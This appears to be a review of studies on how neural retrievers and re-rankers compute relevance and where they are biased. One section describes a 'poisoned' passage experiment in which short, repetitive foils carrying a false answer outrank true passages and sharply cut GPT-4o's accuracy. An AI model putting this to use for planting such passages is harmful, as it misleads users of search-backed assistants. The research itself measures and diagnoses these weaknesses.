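The information leaked through the attention weights. Suppose [CLS]'s attention weight on itself is 0.6 for one passage and 0.2 for another. The researchers set the weights on other tokens to zero after the head had scaled all the weights to sum to one, so the 0.6 and 0.2 remained, and these values depend on the text. If the researchers had removed the other tokens before the scaling, the weight would have been 1 for both passages. Vast and colleagues acknowledge the leak and consider it smaller in their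 other blocking experiments, where more tokens remain visible. Blocking every route into [CLS], including its own, leaves no weight that could leak information, so the finding that [CLS] collects evidence late is not affected.

The leak means that [CLS]'s attention weight on itself in MiniLM varies with relevance closely enough to rank passages fairly well. To find out whether this weight rises or falls with relevance, the researchers blocked all other attention and set the weight in steps from 0 to 1 for one query and an unrelated passage. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, where the curve went both up and down, and 0.14 for MonoBERT-large.

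Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM detects signs of non-relevance. When the text contains such signs, [CLS] incorporates them and the score drops. Otherwise, [CLS] attends to itself and the score stays high. Four MiniLM heads (3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11) also attend more strongly between query and passage when the passage is not relevant, on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. MonoBERT-base has two heads with a weaker form of this pattern, and MonoBERT-large has none.

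The test used only one pair, but more pairs would not strengthen the evidence. With all other attention blocked and the remaining weight fixed by hand, the text cannot influence [CLS], so every pair would give the same curve. The main weakness is that the network is never in this state in normal use, and the 0.92 only measures how close the curve is to a straight line. A version of MiniLM trained with harder negatives behaved differently, predicting "relevant" at every weight.

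The idea also has to fit the ablation by Lu and colleagues, in which disabling the matching heads lowered MiniLM's scores to a probability of about 0.01. If MiniLM called a passage relevant unless it found evidence to the contrary, one might expect the scores to stay high. The two results are compatible if the evidence of non-relevance is a query word without a match. With rarity weights rᵢ and matching scores Mᵢ between 0 and 1, a soft word count can be written in two ways:

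Σ rᵢ × Mᵢ = Σ rᵢ − Σ rᵢ × (1 − Mᵢ)

The left side adds credit for matched words, while the right side subtracts a penalty for unmatched words from the query's maximum score. Both give the same score, so a ranker that detects non-relevance in this sense may order passages exactly like one that detects relevance. It is still unknown whether MiniLM's four heads respond to unmatched words or to something else, such as a change of subject.

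### Unfamiliar datasets

The general sequence and most of the matching heads were the same on the six datasets outside the training domain. How much the other important parts changed depended on the model. In MiniLM, largely the same heads and neurons had the highest attribution on every dataset. In the two MonoBERT models, the top 1% by attribution changed so much across the six datasets that hardly any heads or neurons were in it every time.

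Vast and colleagues take this as a sign that MiniLM has a more consistent mechanism, perhaps because it learned from another model's attention patterns. They also suspect that MonoBERT has more parameters than it needs and has learned several ways of doing the same thing. If many parts contribute about equally, small differences between datasets will change which of them reach the top 1%, even if the overall computation changes little. On unfamiliar data, all three models' lead over BM25 shrinks from about 0.2 to about 0.06 in nDCG@10, so MiniLM's greater consistency does not make its rankings noticeably more robust.

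Vast and colleagues also conclude that cross-encoders rely more on exact matches when the material is unfamiliar. In their discriminant analysis, relevant passages were harder to separate from hard negatives than from easy ones. Both distinctions were harder on unfamiliar datasets, where the improvement from layer to layer also came later. They reason that exact matching happens early and semantic matching late, so if relevant passages and hard negatives have similar vectors through more layers, the model must be depending on the words they share.

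This argument is indirect, because the vectors would also be harder to separate if the model's semantic matching simply worked less well on medical or financial text, even if the model relied no more on exact matches. The labels may also contribute. In the finance collection and one of the biomedical ones, annotators marked only relevant passages, so the hard negatives are unjudged BM25 results, some of which may be relevant.

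The study's more direct measure, the share of attention that the matching heads gave to identical tokens, followed similar patterns on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The researchers also didn't test the claim by intervention, for example by disabling heads 4.9 and 7.9 on both kinds of data and comparing the loss. Greater reliance on exact matches outside the training domain is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that exact-matching heads exist and matter.

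## Models that encode query and passage separately

The matching heads in MiniLM and MonoBERT link query tokens directly to passage tokens. A bi-encoder has no such links, so if a query and a passage both contain "Wellesley", the shared word can raise the score only if the encoder preserves it in both vectors. If the encoder stored the passage only as "about a college in Massachusetts", the passage would get the same score for a question about Wellesley as for one about Amherst.

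In a single-vector model, the score is the dot product of the query vector q and the passage vector p, each typically 768 numbers long in a model built on BERT-base:

score(q, p) = q · p = Σ qₖ × pₖ

None of these numbers corresponds to a particular word, so nobody can tell how much of the score came from "Wellesley". ColBERT is easier to analyze because it keeps a vector for every token.

### How ColBERT adds up its matches

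For each query token, ColBERT finds the passage token with the most similar vector, then adds up these best similarities:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Here are invented similarities for the query "cats pregnant" and the passage "Gestation in felines lasts weeks", leaving out "in":

| Query token | gestation | felines | lasts | weeks | Best match |
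|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| pregnant | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The score is 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55. The passage "Cats sleep all day" might score 0.95 for "cats" but only 0.30 for "pregnant", for a total of 1.25. ColBERT would then give the higher rank to the passage that shares no word with the query.

Because only the best match counts, a second "cats" adds nothing unless its context brings its vector closer to the query word's. The formula also has no weight for rare words, although some earlier neural rankers had one built in, as *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) points out. Rarity can still matter indirectly. If "the" scores 0.9 in every passage, it doesn't affect their order, but a rare word that scores 0.9 in some passages and 0.4 in others affects it a lot.

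ColBERT can also search a whole collection. According to *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025), the software finds the passage tokens most similar to each query token, collects the passages they come from, and computes full scores only for those passages.

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, used this formula to study how much each word contributes. They used a slightly simplified ColBERT to re-rank up to 1,000 BM25 passages for each of 400 TREC queries. To measure a word's importance, they dropped it from the sum and compared the new ranking with the old one, using a correlation that gives more weight to the top places. A correlation near 1 means the word hardly mattered.

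Rarer words were more important, but the correlation between this measure and IDF was only −0.4, so IDF explains about 16% of the variation. One query shows why the link is loose:

| Word | the | symptoms | of | shingles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original ranking after removal | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Dropping "shingles" changes the ranking little more than dropping "of", because the query's "of" mostly matches "shingles" in the passages. Query tokens attend to each other inside the encoder, so the vector for "of" carries some of the meaning of "shingles". MiniLM similarly spreads information about rare query words to the other query words. Another possible reason is that BM25 selected the candidate passages, so most may contain "shingles" anyway, and removing its contribution would then change their order little.

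Formal and colleagues also measured how much more a query word contributes, on average, when its best match is the same word rather than a different one. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the difference was 0.11 for "of", 0.35 for "causes" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". Across all query words, the difference correlated with IDF at 0.667. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because it adds up the contributions of each word's pieces, and rare words tend to split into more pieces.

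A test on single pieces avoids this problem. The researchers collected the vectors that one piece had in different passages and measured how far they pointed in a common direction. This measure had a correlation of 0.77 with IDF. The vectors of rare words stay much the same across passages, while those of common words vary with context. In "when did family feud come out", a query about a television show, the best match for "come" was a token not in the query 97% of the time, such as "july" or "released". Rare words also have fewer vectors to compare, which makes a common direction more likely by chance. That can't explain why the pattern was much stronger after ranking training than before, so training on relevance labels evidently encourages exact matching of rare words.

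ColBERT therefore relies on exact matches more for some words than for others. It depends heavily on finding the same word for "hypertrophy", but matches "come" with almost anything that fits the context. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) likewise found that ColBERT, like traditional retrieval models, favours important words and exact matches.

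### Words that were rare in training

BM25 can match a new word without training, but an encoder can preserve a word only if it has learned to represent it. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words!*, tested whether this puts neural retrievers at a disadvantage. They computed the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight of each query word twice, once from the passages that assessors judged relevant and once from the top 100 passages that a model retrieved. If the second weight is lower, the model retrieved too few passages containing the word.

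For the query "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia", the weight of "legionella" is 14.85 in the relevant passages, 15.08 in BM25's results, 13.65 in ColBERT's and 10.63 in a plain bi-encoder's. If the weights are natural logarithms, the bi-encoder's shortfall of 4.2 means that the odds ratio favouring passages with the word is about 70 times smaller in its results than in the relevant passages.

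The next table gives the average difference between the two weights for the TREC queries and for two other datasets, one on Covid-19 research and one on finance. The last column compares TREC queries containing an important word that was familiar from training with those containing an unfamiliar one, which occurred in fewer than ten of the more than 500,000 training queries. SPLADE represents a text as weights on words, including related words the text doesn't contain.

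| Model | Difference, TREC | Difference, other datasets | Change in nDCG@10 for unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | +0.83 | +0.10 |
| SPLADE | +0.03 | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| ColBERT | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.38 |
| TAS-B (one vector) | −0.07 | −0.17 | about 0 |
| Plain bi-encoder (one vector) | −0.26 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

All the neural models gave significantly less weight to important words when those words were unfamiliar. They also gave too little weight to words that were much more common in the new collection than in MS MARCO. The researchers conclude that the models have learned how important words are in their training data and do not adjust well to other text.

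The effect on ranking quality is less certain. The last column compares 55 queries with a familiar important word to 37 with an unfamiliar one (nine have both), and one group may be harder. BM25 did better on the second group, probably because the unfamiliar words are rarer and so separate passages more sharply. ColBERT dropped the most even though its average difference was small, and TAS-B did not drop. TAS-B and the plain bi-encoder both use a single vector, so architecture alone doesn't determine how well a model handles unfamiliar words. The plain bi-encoder was trained with other queries' passages as negatives. Most of these are easy to rule out, so training may have done little to make the model preserve exact words.

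A low weight is also not always a fault. TAS-B ranked the TREC passages better than BM25 even though it retrieved fewer passages containing the important words. Some of the passages it retrieved instead may have answered the question in different words.

### Repeated words in TAS-B

TAS-B can reward repeated query words only if the passage's vector reflects repetition, and its encoder has to register the repetition without knowing which word anyone will search for. Catherine Chen, Jack Merullo and Carsten Eickhoff looked for the responsible parts in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. TAS-B has six layers with 12 heads each. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they compared these two passages:

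| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. a |
| Query word added | The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. snowfall |

The filler "a" keeps the lengths equal. The researchers then patched one attention head at a time in the baseline run and calculated how much of the gain from the added word each head restored.

Patching four attention heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) restored the full gain, and ablating them lowered performance considerably. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to earlier copies of itself. These heads detect duplicates within the passage, so they would presumably respond to any repeated word, whether or not it is in the query. By layers 4 and 5, the information has moved to [CLS], which supplies the passage's vector. In MiniLM, by contrast, path patching found heads that compare the passage with the query.

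The heads had a strong effect on the top 10% of passages for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. Another possible reason is that many low-ranked passages don't contain the chosen word, so adding it creates no duplicate to detect.

Two reproductions show how much the result depends on the input. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* found that the original code had put the filler in the wrong place, and that head 3.8 no longer stood out once this was corrected. When the word came at the start of the passage, patching the other three heads lowered the score. Adding another copy of the word also had an unreliable effect, lowering the score in about 8% of pairs at first but in 39% once ten copies were already there. Passages that end in ten copies of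 one word are unlike normal text, though, so the 39% figure may not reflect the effect of ordinary repetition.

*Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* confirmed all four heads for English passages with the word at the end, but found no prominent heads for Spanish or Chinese, possibly because TAS-B was pretrained in English. The study also looked for a length penalty. Adding one irrelevant word did not lower scores consistently, so the researchers doubled the length of the passages with copies of the word "guantanamo". This lowered the scores, and patching located the effect in [CLS] in the later layers.

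### Short passages, early answers and repeated names

TAS-B's vector thus reflects repetition, length and position as well as content. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly such properties affect scores compared with the presence of an answer. They used Re-DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia text in which annotators marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns each triple into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?") whose answer is the last part of the triple. The researchers kept questions for which exactly one sentence of the article contains both the subject and the answer, which let them move that sentence, replace it or surround it with other sentences.

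They built 250 pairs for each test and scored them with six single-vector models: Dragon+, Dragon-RoBERTa, COCO-DR, RetroMAE, and two versions of Contriever, one trained without relevance labels and the other fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

| Test | First passage | Second passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the answer sentence | Opens with a sentence that names only the subject | Dragon models favour the first most clearly; Contriever without labels favours the second |
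| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end | Models favour the first |
| Literal match | Uses the same short name as the query | Uses a longer name for the same subject | Models favour the first |
| Brevity | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence plus the rest of the text | Models favour the first |
| Repetition | Two added sentences name the subject | Two added sentences do not | Models favour the first, but less strongly |

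In the last four tests, both passages contain the answer. BM25, which scores passages by counting words, has all of these preferences by design except the one for early information. Models that compare meanings as vectors have apparently learned much of the same behavior.

The researchers measured each preference with a paired t-statistic:

t = mean score difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

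With 250 pairs, t is about 16 when the mean difference equals one standard deviation, and any t above 1.97 is statistically significant. For literal matches, t was between 13 and 18 in all six models. The answer often produced a smaller t than the distracting properties, which Fayyaz and colleagues consider a serious weakness. But the edits differ greatly in size. The brevity test removes most of a passage, while the answer test replaces one sentence, so a smaller t for the answer is not surprising.

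The results of the individual tests also have other possible explanations. In the answer test, one question asks about the sister city of the Italian town of Leonessa, and the answer sentence says that Leonessa "is twinned with" a French town. The sentence matches the question by meaning, but a model could prefer it for the word "twinned" and ignore the French town's name. ABNIRML, by MacAvaney and colleagues, used a stricter test in which only the answer changed. In the repetition test, sentences that name the subject are also more likely to be about it. A model can also sensibly prefer the literal name, because a passage about "Houshang Seyhoun" might concern someone other than the "Seyhun" in the query.

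### Combining the preferences against the answer

In their hardest test, the researchers gave all the features that raise a passage's score to the passage without the answer, which they call the foil. The foil gives the subject's name twice and adds one sentence that mentions it. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil gives the title twice and says that the game received mixed reviews. The competing passage has a sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, between two copies of the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria.

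| Model | Pairs in which it preferred the passage with the answer |
|---|---|
| Contriever, no labels | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 0.8% |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

For Dragon+, 1.2% is three pairs out of 250. ReasonIR-8B, with 8 billion parameters and training for questions that require reasoning, did little better.

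Fayyaz and colleagues think that unrelated text dilutes the evidence when a model compresses a passage into one vector. This is plausible for the single-vector models but doesn't easily explain the results for ColBERTv2, which uses only the best match in the passage for each query token. The query token "publisher" should match a token in the sentence about Ubisoft better than any in a sentence about reviews. Perhaps the surrounding sentences about Nigeria alter the token vectors in the answer sentence, which weakens even the best matches.

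BM25 would probably fail most of these pairs too, since the foil is short and repeats the name three times, so the test doesn't show that vectors are worse than word counts. The researchers didn't test a cross-encoder on the pairs, but one might have some of the same problems. Parry and colleagues found that unrelated text at the start of a passage lowers the scores of monoT5, which is a cross-encoder.

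### What the 34% drop measures

To estimate how much bad retrieval harms a chatbot's answers, Fayyaz and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2024 each question with one passage at a time. They also tested a "poisoned" version of the foil, which includes a sentence with the true answer replaced by a plausible but false one, such as Electronic Arts instead of Ubisoft.

| Passage supplied | GPT-4o mini, correct answers | GPT-4o, correct answers |
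|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| None | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil without the answer | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Poisoned foil | 32.0% | 30.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a 34% drop, is the fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.8% with no passage to 30.8% with the poisoned one. This is a drop of 34 percentage points, or slightly more than half of its correct answers. The ordinary foil lowered accuracy by only two points from the no-passage level. Accuracy was 31 points lower with the foil and 63 points lower with the poisoned passage than with the passage containing the answer.

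The 34-point drop thus measures how much a chatbot relies on a false statement it is given. As for the retrievers, five of the six single-vector models scored the poisoned passage above the true one in every pair, and the sixth, Contriever trained without labels, did so in 98.8% of pairs. The experiment didn't include a search of a full collection, where other passages with the correct answer could also have been retrieved.

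### From constructed pairs to real collections

The same six models did far better on an ordinary search task made from the same data, with 7,170 questions and about 106,000 passages. Their nDCG@10 was 0.48 to 0.55, and they ranked 53% to 63% of the relevant passages in the top ten. An accuracy of 1% on the foil pairs therefore means that a retriever nearly always ranks a particular kind of bad passage above a particular kind of good one, not that it nearly always misses the answer.

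How often such pairs occur depends on the collection. An encyclopaedia article about a Nigerian town will rarely name the publisher of a video game. But splitting long documents into fixed lengths can produce passages that cover several subjects, and people who want to manipulate search results can write short, repetitive pages. The test is most informative about deliberate attacks of this kind.

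An error analysis by Fayyaz and colleagues gives some idea of which preferences matter in less artificial cases. They examined 60 retrieval failures and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Long document | 55% |
| Missing answer | 32% |
| Literal match | 18% |
| Repetition | 10% |
| Position | 3% |

Length was by far the most common problem. Position accounted for only two failures, even though it had a strong effect in the controlled pairs. The sample is small, and the researchers treated it as preliminary. Still, a large t-statistic in a controlled test is evidently a poor guide to how often a preference causes errors.

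### Whether rewriting the query helps

Many chatbots have a language model rephrase the user's question before the search. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces the preferences for short, early, literal and repetitive text. They tested six retrievers, five single-vector models and ColBERTv2, on 200 of the constructed pairs for each preference. Besides plain rewriting, they tried two methods in which the language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question. HyDE searches with that passage alone, and Query2Doc adds it to the original query.

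Plain rewriting seemed to work best. It reduced the average size of t by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, compared with 20% for HyDE and 30% for Query2Doc. But on the foil pairs, rewriting left the accuracy of RetroMAE and Contriever unchanged at 0.0% and 0.8%, and raised COCO-DR's only from 2.0% to 3.6%.

The formula for t suggests how both results can be true. With 200 pairs, a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.6 give a t of 8.8. If rewriting makes the scores noisier and the standard deviation rises to 3.5, t falls to 4.0 although the retriever still favours the same passages by the same average margin. To check for this, Goyal and colleagues measured how closely the scores follow each property across passages:

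| Property | Correlation with original query | Change, rewriting | Change, HyDE | Change, Query2Doc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.36 | −10% | −56% | −48% |
| Word overlap | 0.43 | +7% | −20% | −36% |
| Position of the answer | 0.11 | +373% | +2% | +55% |
| Repetition | 0.21 | +112% | +59% | +13% |

Rewriting the queries made scores depend more on position and repetition, even though the t-statistic fell for both. The researchers conclude that rewriting mostly masks these preferences with noise. The 373% figure is large partly because the original correlation was so low, but its direction fits the failure on the foil pairs. The rewritten queries were very similar to the originals. They were one word longer on average, and a typical rewrite changed "When was X published?" to "What is the publication date of X?"

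HyDE's imaginary passages reduced the effects of length and word overlap more convincingly. They raised COCO-DR's accuracy on the foil pairs to 20%, though RetroMAE and Contriever stayed at 4% or below. HyDE also introduces the risk that the language model will write about the wrong person. When asked where Cesare Mori was born, it wrote about the death of Cesare Borgia.

The best foil result, 26% for COCO-DR, came from a version of HyDE. For each pair, the researchers first trained the language model on the Wikipedia text used to make the passages. No search engine could use this version as it stands, because it would have to know which article holds the answer before searching for it.

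There is a limit to what any change to the query can achieve. In a single-vector model, the preference for passage p₁ over passage p₂ is

q · p₁ − q · p₂ = q · (p₁ − p₂)

Rewriting the query changes q but not the difference between the passage vectors. A better query can make that difference matter less, but if the encoder hardly recorded a sentence at the end of a passage, no query can recover it. Goyal and colleagues similarly distinguish preferences that arise when query and passage are compared, such as literal matching, from those built into the passage vectors, such as position, which probably require changes to the retriever to correct.

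Dense retrievers' preference for early answers seems to result largely from training data in which answers tend to appear early, so a retriever trained on other data may not have it. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained models of different designs on synthetic data that put the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of documents. Training on an even mixture of positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, while average retrieval quality remained competitive.

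## When the right passage shares few words with the query

A wrong passage sometimes shares more words with the query than the right one does, in ordinary data as well as in pairs built to expose dense retrievers' bias toward literal matches. BM25 gets these cases wrong because it scores passages by matching words, but a ranker that judges meaning should get many of them right.

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared six re-rankers with BM25 on three datasets to test how well the re-rankers do when the right passage shares few words with the query.

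| Dataset | Query | Candidate passages | Queries | Candidates per query | Correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | A question typed into a search engine | Pieces of one Wikipedia page | 3,759 | 16 | 1 |
| LitQA2 | A question about a biology paper | Paragraphs of that paper | 124 | 145 | 1 |
| DRUID | A claim that fact-checkers examined | Extracts from different web pages | 875 | 4 | 2 |

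In DRUID, a passage counts as correct if it contains enough information to judge the claim true or false.

Two of the six re-rankers are BERT-style encoders from Jina AI. *jina-reranker-v1-turbo-en* uses a variant of BERT, and the larger *jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual* (2024) uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Three are larger decoder models, the kind that generates text: a BGE re-ranker built on Google's Gemma, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which the researchers prompted to sort the passages. The sixth is a commercial Cohere model whose design the paper doesn't describe.

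The table shows precision at rank one, the share of queries whose top passage is correct. For the last column, Hagström and colleagues replaced the human labels on DRUID with labels based on BM25's scores.

| Re-ranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | Agreement with BM25, DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Jina turbo (encoder) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Jina base (encoder) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
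| BGE-Gemma (decoder) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini (decoder) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o (decoder) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

On NQ, every re-ranker beat BM25, GPT-4o by 39 points. On DRUID, the best re-rankers beat BM25 by only seven points, and all six agreed with BM25 more often than with the annotators. The two OpenAI models did badly on LitQA2, probably because they had to sort its long lists in overlapping windows of 20 passages.

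### Measuring how far a wrong passage is ahead

To find the cases in which word overlap points the wrong way, Hagström and colleagues defined a separation measure for each query:

D = (highest BM25 score among the correct passages) − (highest BM25 score among the incorrect passages)

Suppose BM25 gives the correct passages scores of 8 and 5, and the incorrect ones 14 and 3. Then D = 8 − 14 = −6, so the passage whose words best match the query is incorrect. When D is positive, BM25 ranks a correct passage first.

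BGE-Gemma did much worse when D was clearly negative:

| Dataset | Share of queries with D below −0.5 | Precision on those queries | Precision on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 32% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| LitQA2 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| DRUID | 20% | 0.24 | 0.85 |

The other five showed the same pattern on DRUID. Their precision ranged from 0.10 (Cohere) to 0.34 (GPT-4o mini) on the low-separation claims, and from 0.77 to 0.83 on the rest.

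One of these claims, with a D of −3.59, is that George Washington said "Government is not reason; it is not eloquence; it is force". The full text of the correct passage is "There is no record of Washington ever making this statement." The incorrect passage with the highest BM25 score comes from a fact-checking article. It repeats the claim almost word for word and traces part of the quotation to a centuries-old saying about water and fire, but the extract doesn't include a verdict. BM25 fails here by definition. The paper uses the example to illustrate low separation and doesn't record which of the six re-rankers also failed.

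### Do shared words cause the errors?

The Washington example has at least two explanations. A re-ranker might rank the longer passage higher because it contains the claim's words. It might also score the correct passage low because "this statement" could refer to anything Washington ever said. Hagström and colleagues link the errors to both lexical distractors (wrong passages that resemble the query) and missing context. D can't separate the two explanations, because a passage that refers to its subject only as "it" or "this statement" has both fewer word matches and less context.

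When D was negative, Cohere chose a correct passage 10% of the time, Jina turbo 13% and Jina base 18%. All three did worse than chance. Every DRUID claim has at most five passages and at least one correct one, so a random choice would be right at least 20% of the time, and usually more often. Some of these cases may be hard, since a negative D means that BM25 has failed, and when one method fails on a query, others often fail too for unrelated reasons. But difficulty alone should push a re-ranker towards guessing, so something about the wrong passages must have led these three to rank them higher.

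Word overlap could explain this ranking, but so could topic, because passages that share many words with a claim are usually also closer to its subject. The extract about Washington's supposed saying discusses the exact quotation in the claim, so a re-ranker that understood every sentence and ranked by topic would also put it first.

The researchers' experiment with the prompt suggests that this accounts for some of the errors. In the standard setting, the query was the bare claim, with no instruction to look for evidence. They then put the question "Is the following claim accurate?" before the claim and added the name of the person or outlet that made it. GPT-4o's precision on DRUID rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and it now agreed with the annotators more often than with BM25. The passages had not changed, so GPT-4o had evidently been able to recognise many correct passages that it had ranked lower.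 Jina base and GPT-4o mini each gained seven points, and the other three re-rankers gained one to four. BM25 also gained two points, so a little of the improvement may come from matching the added name.

Adding page titles to the passages was meant to supply missing context. On NQ, this raised the precision of both Jina models, BGE-Gemma and Cohere by 8 to 13 points, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.85. On DRUID, where many titles were missing or inaccurate, no re-ranker gained more than four points. The added context could explain the NQ gains, but so could word matching. All the candidates for an NQ question come from one page, so they received the same title. A passage that had said only "it" now contained the name of its subject, so passages that had already named it lost their advantage. Something like this must explain BM25's four-point gain, since BM25 doesn't use context.

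### What agreement with BM25 can prove

The high agreement with BM25 on DRUID is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure apparently counts more than matches with BM25's first choice. On the low-separation claims, BM25's first choice was always wrong and GPT-4o mini's was right 34% of the time, so their first choices could have matched on at most 66% of these claims, yet the reported agreement is 75%. The BM25-based labels may mark several high-scoring passages per claim, which would make agreement easier to reach.

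Even a strict measure of agreement with BM25 can't show that a re-ranker counts words, because relevant passages tend to contain the query's words anyway. The same limit applies to Rau and Kamps's comparison of rankings. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* compared whole rankings of eight news articles using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The τ with BM25 was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, or about 60%, 66% and 70% of pairs in the same order. GPT-5-mini is presumably the most capable of the three, yet it agreed with BM25 the most, so agreement doesn't seem to be a sign of crude word matching.

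The DRUID researchers used Cohere's re-ranker to select their passages from the web, so most passages that a neural re-ranker could easily have rejected were gone before the comparison with BM25. This probably lowered Cohere's results the most, though models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

Hagström and colleagues suggest that the re-rankers barely beat BM25 on DRUID because web pages contain more distractors. Their figures don't support this. Only 20% of DRUID claims had a clearly negative D, compared with 32% of NQ questions, perhaps because the lists are so much shorter. BGE-Gemma's lead over BM25 can be split into two parts, since BM25 gets none of the low-separation queries right:

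| Dataset | Lead from low-separation queries | Lead from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.32 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10 | 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.68) ≈ 0.12 |
| DRUID | 0.20 × 0.24 ≈ 0.05 | 0.80 × (0.85 − 0.83) ≈ 0.02 |

The larger change is in the last column. When word overlap doesn't favor a wrong passage, BM25 is right for 83% of DRUID claims but only about 68% of NQ questions, so a better method has less room to improve on DRUID. BM25 also has an easier task on DRUID because about two of the four passages are correct.

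An experiment that adds the words directly avoids most of these problems. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) took passages that both people and language models had labelled non-relevant and inserted one sentence at the start. Language models gave the passages higher relevance labels even when the sentence contained words from the query but did not match its meaning. Inserting the query itself overrode their earlier judgment in most cases. The models were grading passages, which differs slightly from re-ranking, and an insertion has most influence at the start of a passage. Still, this is better evidence that shared words themselves affect a judgment than any correlation with BM25. It complements the finding that matching heads in cross-encoders separate relevant passages less clearly from hard negatives.

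### Passages that differ by a negation

Researchers can also hold the words nearly constant and change the meaning. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) does this with 2,556 pairs of paragraphs, drawn from natural paragraphs containing a negation and versions that people had edited to change or undo it. In one pair, the first paragraph explains that cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada". In the other, steel replaced nickel throughout both countries and elsewhere in the Americas. Crowdworkers wrote one question for each paragraph, in this case about which countries did not replace nickel and which did. They could not use words that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so exact matching can hardly help a ranker choose between them.

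A ranker gets credit only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both questions:

| Top paragraph, question 1 | Top paragraph, question 2 | Questions right | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

Random ordering gets ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs right. A ranker that ignores the negation puts the same paragraph first both times and scores zero, although half its individual answers are right. A score below 25% is therefore a sign that the ranker consistently prefers one paragraph.

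A weighted soft count of matching words, like the one that approximates MiniLM's scores, should behave in almost this way. Suppose the two questions differ only in the word "not". The words they share favour one paragraph by the same amount, A, in both cases. For the question with "not", the difference between the paragraphs' scores is

A + r × (M₁ − M₂)

where r is the rarity weight of "not" and M₁ and M₂ measure how well each paragraph matches it. "Not" is a very common word, so r is small. With the invented values A = −0.10, r = 0.05, M₁ = 0.7 and M₂ = 0.1, the difference is −0.10 + 0.03 = −0.07. The second paragraph still comes first for both questions.

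The 2023 results fit this prediction for models that encode the query and the passage separately. Cross-encoders did better, though the two with the smallest gains over chance could hardly be called sensitive to negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed most of the scores and added newer models. *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested re-rankers that write out their reasoning before judging a passage. The table combines results from the three papers.

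| Ranker | Type | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Best bi-encoder of 2023 | One vector per text | 11.1% |
| ColBERTv1 | One vector per token | 19.7% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 39.0% |
| RocketQA v2 | Cross-encoder, 85 million parameters | 22.4% |
| MonoT5-base | Cross-encoder, 223 million | 34.9% |
| MonoT5-3B | Cross-encoder, 2.85 billion | 50.6% |
| RankLlama 7B | Decoder that scores each passage | 31.6% |
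| BGE-reranker-v2-m3 | Cross-encoder, 568 million | 43.5% |
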